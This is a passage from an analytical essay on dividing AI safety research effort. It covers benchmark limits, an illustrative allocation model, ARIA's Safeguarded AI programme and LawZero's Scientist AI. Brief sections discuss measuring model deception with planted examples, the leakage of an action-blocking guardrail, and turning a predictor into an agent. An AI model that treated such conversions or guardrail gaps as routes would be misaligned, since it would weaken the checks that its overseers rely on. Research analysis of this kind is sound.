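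Another objection is that no evidence could disprove the tax, because nobody can observe lost ideas. Lotfi and colleagues admit they cannot name one. They compare the situation to conservation, in which people protect biodiversity without knowing which species will prove essential. The comparison justifies keeping some variety but doesn't establish how much. Their historical examples are all ideas that survived, so they show that neglected ideas can be valuable but not how often neglected ideas are lost.

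Proponents of spreading the effort offer time limits and later checks on the results to critics who fear that protected venues would shelter bad work. They also doubt that company laboratories can explore for everyone, because a few firms would then choose the questions.

The last argument for spreading effort is that doing so needlessly would lose the field some efficiency, while concentrating on current systems may already mean discarding what the field needs most. But inefficiency could be very harmful in safety research. If dangerous systems are only a few years away, people who spend those years on an idea that matures in 2045 will not have helped.

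### Which safety properties can people specify?

The paper's distinction between capability and safety fits some safety properties well, most clearly fairness. Suppose a program predicts who will reoffend in two groups of 100 people. In group A, 50 people will reoffend, and the program flags 40 of them and 10 others. In group B, 20 will reoffend, and it flags 16 of them and 4 others. In both groups, it flags 80% of the people who will reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags will reoffend. But it wrongly flags 20% of the people in group A who will not reoffend (10 of 50), and only 5% of those in group B (4 of 80).

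When the two groups reoffend at different rates, no adjustment can make all three figures equal for both groups unless the program makes no mistakes. Researchers can calculate each figure exactly, but which one a court should care about is a moral question. Using a benchmark that scored only one figure would settle that question without discussion.

Other safety properties have criteria as clear as those of any capability. Engineers can require that a program never write outside its own memory, or that a robot arm stop within a tenth of a second when somebody opens the gate, and then test or prove whether the system complies. Lotfi and colleagues accept that operational limits such as energy use suit benchmarks, and that contested questions can be formulated precisely. But they still treat safety as a whole as contested, which is too broad.

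Deception is hard to measure for a different reason. It is a matter of fact whether a model asserts something its internal states represent as false, and public deliberation would not change the answer. Researchers need better instruments to find out, and benchmarks built around planted examples can help them compare those instruments. People also disagree about how to judge some capabilities. Translators disagree about what makes a good translation, for example, but machine translation still progressed using crude scores. Benchmarks are therefore most likely to mislead safety researchers where people disagree about the goal, or where a model could pass the test without having the property being tested.

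### An illustrative portfolio

A simple calculation shows what these arguments imply for the division of effort. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose the field has 100 researchers, and there is an 80% chance that current methods will lead to the systems that matter. In either case, n researchers working on the right kind of system have a 1 − e^(−n/50) chance of making it safe, so each extra person adds less than the one before. If p is the chance that current methods lead to those systems, and n people work on current systems while the rest work on the alternative, then

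overall chance of success = p × (1 − e^(−n/50)) + (1 − p) × (1 − e^(−(100 − n)/50))

With everyone on current systems, the chance of success is 0.8 × 0.865 = 69.2%. The best split is where moving one more person would no longer help:

best n = 50 + 25 × ln(p / (1 − p))

For p = 0.8, this gives about 85 people on current systems and 15 on the alternative. The chance of success rises only to 70.6%, because the 15 have a 26% chance of solving a problem that has a 20% chance of arising. An even split lowers the chance of success to 63.2%, which is worse than putting everyone on current systems. Above about 88% confidence in current methods, the best allocation puts everyone on them.

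The answer changes a lot with the assumptions. Each row of the table changes one of them and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Best split (current / other) | Success with everyone on current systems | Success with best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 / 15 | 69.2% | 70.6% |
| 60% confidence in current methods | 60 / 40 | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| 90% confidence | 100 / 0 | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| Half as much time | 100 / 0 | 50.6% | 50.6% |
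| Twice as much time | 67 / 33 | 78.5% | 89.2% |
| Half the work on current systems also helps with the other kind | 100 / 0 | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| Half the work on the other kind also helps with current systems | 56 / 44 | 69.2% | 74.9% |

Short timelines favour concentration even if confidence in current methods stays at 80%. With half as much time, researchers are further from solving the main problem, so another person working on it still adds a lot. Short timelines should also raise confidence in current methods, as Christiano argued, because a rival method has less time to appear. With twice as much time, or twice as many people, each extra person adds less to the main problem, and diversifying is worth over 10 percentage points.

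How much of the work would transfer matters just as much. If more than about a fifth of the work on current systems would also help with the alternative, everyone should work on current systems. The experiments with recurrent and diffusion models suggest that much of it would carry over to other neural networks, but nobody knows how much would carry over to something like Byrnes's brain-like AI. The last row fits theorists who believe their work applies to any agent. Ngo, for example, wants to use agent foundations to align neural networks that developers built without understanding intelligence.

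The example also assumes that researchers know what the alternative is. If the remaining 20% is split equally between two unrelated designs, each has only a 10% chance, and everyone should work on current systems. Byrnes can say what to study, so his position is stronger than a general warning that AI might change.

Lotfi and colleagues would probably object to quantifying this. They say that less diversity is harmful in expectation under genuine uncertainty, but in the example that is true only below 88% confidence. The calculation also treats researchers as interchangeable, though a good logician might be a poor red-teamer. And it ignores the option of reassigning people later, which makes concentrating now safer unless the change comes as quickly as Byrnes expects.

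### Programmes outside the mainstream

A few organisations already fund a variety of safety approaches. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, committed £59 million to its programme on formal guarantees, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme uses an approach called Guaranteed Safe AI, in which a separate checker blocks any output that fails a formal specification. ARIA planned to build a toolkit for writing specifications, models of the world and proofs, and specialised AI to use it. In June 2025 it was offering £18 million for a single team to lead the machine-learning part, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025).

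Five months later ARIA changed course. Its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that frontier AI had improved faster than expected, so funding a broader toolkit would do more good than funding specialised systems. The programme has a new director, Nora Ammann, and in 2026 ARIA described the programme's aim as building that toolkit and demonstrating its value in cybersecurity. The open call will fund only a small number of projects.

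The main objection to Guaranteed Safe AI remains the difficulty of specifying safety and modelling the world. Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, because engineers can state many of the requirements exactly, but success there would not show that the approach works in fields where they can't. The programme is also less of a hedge than it was, because it now depends more on general AI systems that other people build.

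LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's organisation in Montreal, began in June 2025 with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences (Waters, *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI*, 2025). Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months (SiliconANGLE, *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab*, 2025). In July, LawZero (2026) announced a grant from the Gates Foundation and a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA. By 2026 it had about 30 employees.

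LawZero starts from the principle that a system can understand the world to any depth without preferring one outcome to another. Its planned Scientist AI would learn from statements labelled with their context, so that it could tell a fact from something a person merely claimed. It would then estimate how probable other statements are. It could be used as a guardrail, estimating the chance that another AI's next action will cause harm and blocking the action if that chance is too high.

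The estimates would have to be very accurate. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and the guardrail blocks any with more than a 1% chance of harm. If the actions it allows have an average risk of 0.1%, about ten of them will still cause harm every day. A deeper objection is that somebody could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action is most likely to achieve a goal and having a program carry out the answer. Companies have good commercial reasons to do this. Scientist AI also uses machine learning on conventional chips, so it adds more variety to what AI is for than to how it works.

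Theoretical work is smaller still, with about a dozen full-time staff in the survey of safety organisations. Byrnes's research is largely one person's attempt to explain how the brain's reward system produces social instincts such as kindness, and how developers could build something similar into AI. Some funders have sought out such unusual work. In *AI alignment topics*, an undated call for proposals, Christiano expected to fund either subjects outside the usual research paradigms or people with unusual backgrounds, so even the leading advocate of prosaic alignment did not want everyone to do conventional machine learning.

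Critics of theory usually complain that theorists have no way to find out when they have gone wrong. A correct proof may not apply to any system that anyone will build. Theorists can reduce this risk by deriving predictions about existing networks and testing them, as Ngo's plan for agent foundations would allow. Byrnes is less able to do this because the system he is preparing for does not exist yet, but he can check his account of social instincts against what neuroscientists know about the brain.
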